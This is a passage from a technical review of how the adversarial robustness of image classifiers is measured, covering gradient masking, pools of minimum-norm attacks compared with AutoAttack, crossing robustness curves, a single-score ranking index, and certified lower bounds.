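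In the experiment behind the last row of the table, 48.8% of images survived PGD on the new network, but only 8.3% survived changes copied from the ordinary network with the same budget. So direct PGD missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 40% of images. This is the second of the five warning signs. The fifth is present too, since raising the budget from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy only from 70% to 56%.

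The Auto-PGD and Square results are weaker evidence than they seem. Zou and colleagues credit Auto-PGD's adaptive search for closing the gap, but they apparently ran these attacks in ℓ∞, where ordinary PGD also finds hardly any gap. The change of norm may explain the gap's closing as much as the better attack does.

Zou and colleagues' ℓ2 PGD also appears to have been weak on other networks. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46% accuracy at a budget of 7, and a pretrained one kept 68%. They attribute this to the architecture's smoother representations, but a failed attack is the likelier explanation. A budget of 7 allows an average change of about 32 brightness levels in every pixel value, and Rony and colleagues fooled an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a mean distance of only 0.134. Zou and colleagues' networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so cross-entropy gradients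 may have vanished as they do after distillation. Repeating the attack with a margin loss would test this.

### A farther boundary or a harder search

Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Their ℓ∞ results fit this conclusion. With a budget of 2/255, the new network was 71.9% accurate and the ordinary one 73.0%. At 4/255, the new network was 49.3% accurate and the ordinary one 47.9%. If the boundary had moved much farther away in ℓ∞, the new network should have been clearly more accurate.

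Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gives different results. Against examples made on the ordinary network, the combined network was 30.9% accurate, while adversarial training alone gave 9.5%. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, the figures were 38.5% and 25.1%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a more distant decision boundary. Direct ℓ2 PGD left the combined network 46.9% accurate, but examples transferred from the network with adversarial training alone reduced its accuracy to 22.6%, so gradient masking also remains.

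None of these figures measures the minimal ℓ2 distance. A change that works within a budget of 7 might stop working below 5, or only below 0.2. A better test would take each copied example that fools the new network and use the Boundary Attack to move it towards the original image. It would do the same on the ordinary network and compare the distances image by image. Suppose PGD with a search over budgets finds a distance of 3.0 for an image on the new network, but the Boundary Attack gets down to 0.2 on both networks. Reinforcement learning would then have made PGD's search harder without giving that image any extra protection measurable with these attacks.

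If the Boundary Attack still found larger distances on the new network, the boundary might really be farther away, or the attack's search might also be harder there. An exact solver could distinguish these explanations for small networks. A researcher could train the same small ReLU design both ways and compute the minimal ℓ∞ distances with MIPVerify, which doesn't follow the network's gradients. Since the large gap appeared only in ℓ2, the comparison would also need a solver that can minimise ℓ2 distance.

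## Ranking models by the smallest distance any attack finds

An attack that works well on one model and badly on another can rank the two in the wrong order. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by running many attacks on each image and keeping the smallest distance any of them found. They used the results to rank 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model in each of the four norms.

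### The pool of attacks

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, the primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD, APGDmin, and σ-zero, which works only in ℓ0. Each run had up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues also aimed each attack at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and restarted most attacks from five random points. This makes roughly 90 runs per image in ℓ2.

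Carlini-Wagner is not in the pool. A limit of 1,000 queries would have restricted its search for the constant c, and PDGD and ALMA are faster attacks built on the same penalty idea. Carlini-Wagner might still have found closer adversarial examples for some images, but we can't tell from the study how often.

Every attack distance is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, so adding a run to the pool either improves the estimate or leaves it unchanged. The robustness curve drawn from the smallest distances can therefore only move down, towards the true curve.

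Attacks with different losses, penalties and step sizes reach different parts of the decision boundary, so the attack that finds the smallest distance varies from image to image. Here are invented distances for three attacks on one model.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |

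A is the best single attack and C is second, but adding C to A doesn't lower the mean distance, because C never finds a smaller distance than A. Adding B, the worst of the three on average, lowers the mean to 0.55.

### Dividing the queries

Running the whole pool on every new model would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a smaller set of runs that does nearly as well. At each step, their greedy algorithm starts a new run or lengthens an existing one, whichever brings the most improvement per query. Improvement is measured by the AttackBench optimality score, averaged over 17 of the 30 models. The algorithm stops when it runs out of queries or when nothing improves the score.

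Suppose A is already in the set, and a full run of B with 1,000 queries would lower the mean distance by 0.15. If the first 200 queries of B already lower it by 0.09, the short run reduces the distance three times as much per query, so the algorithm adds the short run first. It may lengthen the run later, but it never removes queries, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best division of queries.

The real allocations follow the same logic. In ℓ1, the basic FMN run gets only 100 queries, even when the total is 12,000. In ℓ2, DDN gets no queries, although it tied for first on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. Like attack C in the table, DDN apparently adds too little to what the other attacks find.

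Scionis and colleagues saved the allocations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and tested them on the 13 models they had held out. The average optimality scores on these models and on the 17 used to produce the allocations differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations weren't tailored to those 17.

### Results against AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks for comparing defended models, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them. AutoAttack runs four attacks at one fixed perturbation budget: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and the random-search attack Square. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

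The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query set on the 13 held-out models. The scores measure how close each comes to the best curve from the full pool. The last column uses only the standard budget for each norm and dataset, such as 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's mean scores are averages of the published scores for each model.

| Norm | AutoAttack: mean score | 12,000-query set: mean score | Models where the set is at least as good over the whole curve | Models where it is at least as good at the standard budget |
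|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ℓ2 advantage is convincing because it appears in both comparisons. On one ImageNet model at the standard budget, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the new set left 15.5%.

The ℓ∞ result is much weaker than 10 out of 13 suggests. The reference curve comes from the same pool as the new set and excludes AutoAttack's results. AutoAttack's curve is also drawn as straight lines between ten budgets, which can make it look worse than it is. At the standard budget, where neither problem arises, AutoAttack was stronger on 8 of the 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model where 32.2% of images survived AutoAttack and 33.1% survived the new set, so AutoAttack fooled the model on at least nine images that the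 new set missed.

AutoAttack also needed fewer queries for a single budget, between about 200 and 7,000 per image depending on the model and norm. To produce a whole curve, it has to run again at each budget, while the new set measures a distance for every image in a single run.

### Curves that cross

A ranking at one budget is a poor guide to the ranking at other budgets if the robustness curves cross. Risse and colleagues made this argument in 2020 and found that 12 of the 22 recent conference papers they surveyed reported results for only one budget. The table adds two more of their CIFAR-10 networks to the pair compared earlier, again under PGD in ℓ∞. MMR is a training method that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

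| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last. It leads the robust loss by 5 percentage points at 1/255 and trails it by 11 at 4/255, so by linear interpolation the two curves cross at about 1.9/255. The ℓ2 curves in the same study, which Risse and colleagues measured with the Carlini-Wagner attack, also cross several times.

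They proved that crossings can be arbitrarily frequent. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, they showed how to construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other.

Scionis and colleagues found that the rankings of newer models changed a lot. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

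Some of these changes in rank reflect tiny differences in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget, three of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies of 70.1%, 70.3% and 70.4% under the 12,000-query set, so the highest and lowest differ by three images out of 1,000. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models that changed order above the standard budget, so most of the reordering there apparently happens at smaller budgets.

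Other pairs of models have accuracy curves that cross with large gaps on both sides. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ1 attacks has an accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 70.3% for a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks. But the ℓ1-trained model's mean ℓ2 distance is 24% larger, so it must be more accurate by a wide margin at larger budgets.

### One score for a whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose the *Defense Optimality Index*, which gives each model a single score per norm without requiring a choice of budget. The index compares each model with a hypothetical ideal model whose distance for each image is the largest measured on any of the ranked models. A model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve.

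Suppose model A's distances on two images are 0.4 and 1.0, and model B's are 0.8 and 0.5. The ideal model has the larger distance on each image, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.9. The area under a model's curve is its mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, so A scores 0.70/0.90, or 78%, and B scores 0.65/0.90, or 72%.

The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking models by this score is the same as ranking them by mean attack distance.

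This still involves a choice of scale, but hides it. An area gives equal weight to every budget, so the step from 7/255 to 8/255 counts as much as the step from 0 to 1/255. For the networks of Risse and colleagues, adversarial training has an average accuracy of 57.0% over budgets from 1/255 to 2/255, compared with 54.7% for the robust loss. Over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the averages are 31.6% and 41.4%. Someone who worries only about barely visible changes should pick the adversarially trained network, even though the network trained with the robust loss scores higher over the whole range.

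The 2026 ranking contains the same conflict. The model trained on ℓ1 attacks scores 73.9 in ℓ2 and the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks scores 59.5, although the ℓ∞ model is 8 points more accurate at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust, and they advise people to check the budgets that matter for their use.

A useless model can also have a large mean distance. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right 10% of the time, and attacks on the cat pictures always fail because no change to the pixels alters the label. Suppose we count each failure as the largest change the pixel limits allow. Each of the 3,072 pixel values can move by at least 0.5, so that change has an ℓ2 length of at least 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7. The classifier's mean distance over all images is then at least 2.77, about four times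 the 0.673 measured with DDN on an adversarially trained Wide ResNet.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) proved a similar result for averages of certified distances. One example compares two classifiers on data with two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 noisy copies per input (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

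Sun and colleagues also found that published training methods had raised the average by improving results on easy images, but did worse on hard images than a simpler method. If researchers competed on mean attack distance, they would have the same incentive to favor easy images.

Even if one accepts equal weights, two choices remain. The first is the norm, which can change the ranking a lot. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first in ℓ∞ is only 16th of 20 in ℓ2. The second is which changes count as small. Risse and colleagues suggest judging this by the distance between images of different classes. In ℓ∞, the closest such pair they found in CIFAR-10 is 0.27 apart, compared with 0.88 for MNIST and 0.07 for a set of traffic signs. Robustness starts to conflict with accuracy at half this distance, not at the full distance as they suggest. The image halfway between the CIFAR-10 pair is within 0.135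 of both, so no model can be robust on both at that budget.

### Still an upper bound

The main objection to this ranking is that the smallest distance found by a pool of attacks is still only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a new attack that lowers one model's distances more than another's can change their order.

The choice of attack can affect one model much more than another. Shirian and colleagues attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with the same ℓ1 budget. Auto-PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 89.0% of images and the transformer on 63.5%, a gap of 25.5 points. FMN fooled them on 89.7% and 76.0%, a gap of 13.7 points, so nearly half of the transformer's apparent advantage under Auto-PGD came from the choice of attack.

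A pool of attacks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In UG100, the pool's overestimate of the smallest perturbation still varied from 0.3% to 8.8% between networks. In the 2026 ranking, eight CIFAR-10 models have ℓ2 scores between 55.7 and 59.5, a range of 7%. If the new pool's errors vary as much from model to model, the order of those eight is largely unknown.

Scionis and colleagues point out that their ranking hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries. It stayed the same for six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. This shows that longer searches with these attacks wouldn't change the ranking much, but it is weak evidence about new attacks, because all three tiers draw on the same pool. The pool also has no gradient-free attacks, and Scionis and colleagues accept that it can't properly test models with masked gradients.

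The same issue affects a shortcut they recommend for deciding whether a new model beats an established one. They first attack the new model with only 4,000 queries. If its curve is already below the established model's 12,000-query curve, they reject the new model, because more queries could only lower its curve further. But a new attack could also lower the established model's curve. This hardly matters in their example, where the two accuracies at 8/255 are 36.0% and 66.7%. When two models are close, though, the shortcut can't show which is more robust.

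### Lower bounds from certificates

To ensure that future attacks can't change a ranking, we also need a proven lower bound on the smallest distance. Each model's true robustness curve then lies between a certified curve below and an attack curve above. If one model's certified accuracy at some budget is higher than another model's accuracy under attack, the first is more robust at that budget on those images, whatever attacks are found later.

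Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one inexpensive way to get such a bound in ℓ2. Like CLEVER, it divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can fall, but that rate is proven instead of estimated. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how far the list of logits can move per unit of change to the image. The margin falls fastest when one logit falls and another rises by the same amount, which gives a rate of at most √2·L. The minimal distance is therefore at least

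margin / (√2·L).

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for an ordinary network, but usually a huge one. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a margin of 10 guarantees a distance of only 0.00012. Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with a ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but its boundary is about 0.07 away. The other network has a margin of about 0.34 and a guaranteed distance of 0.24.

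Verifiers can give tighter bounds by analysing how the whole network behaves around each image. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such verifier on 200 images per network and ran PGD at the same ℓ2 budget. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Network | ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 24/255 | 49.0% | 55.5% | 6.5 |
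| CNN-B | 24/255 | 49.5% | 59.5% | 10.0 |
| CNN-C | 24/255 | 42.5% | 47.0% | 4.5 |
| ConvSmall | 24/255 | 43.5% | 52.5% | 9.0 |
| ConvDeep | 24/255 | 46.0% | 50.5% | 4.5 |
| ConvLarge | 8/255 | 63.5% | 72.5% | 9.0 |

These brackets are narrow enough to rank some of the models. CNN-B is more robust than CNN-C on these images at 24/255, because its certified accuracy of 49.5% is higher than CNN-C's 47.0% accuracy under attack. The brackets for CNN-A and CNN-B overlap, so they don't show which of the two is more robust.

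The conditions were favourable, though, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant and used tiny budgets. The budget for ConvLarge, the largest network, was 8/255, or about 0.03, which is one-sixteenth of the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The result also depends heavily on the verifier. The older α-CROWN certified only 2.5% of images on ConvLarge, which would leave a gap of 70 points.

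For the kind of models in the 2026 ranking, the upper and lower bounds on robustness are far apart. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Brau and colleagues report that the best CIFAR-10 model under attack keeps 74% accuracy, but none of that is certified. These results show only that its true accuracy under the worst allowed change is between 0% and 74%.

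Models designed for certification have much narrower brackets but are less accurate. In the comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026), AOL Large has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). It certifies 49.0% of images and classifies 71.6% correctly without an attack, so its true accuracy at that budget lies between those two figures. The top model in the 2026 ℓ2 ranking still classifies 77.1% correctly under attack at the larger budget of 0.5, but it has no certificate. It is probably the more robust of the two, but we can't prove that from these numbers.

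Certificates can be wrong too, because software computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a search for bugs in a certifier for Lipschitz-based networks. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small. If L is 1.2 and the program uses 1.0, every certified distance is 20% too large. Attacks are a useful check because a single adversarial example closer than the certified distance proves that the certificate is wrong.
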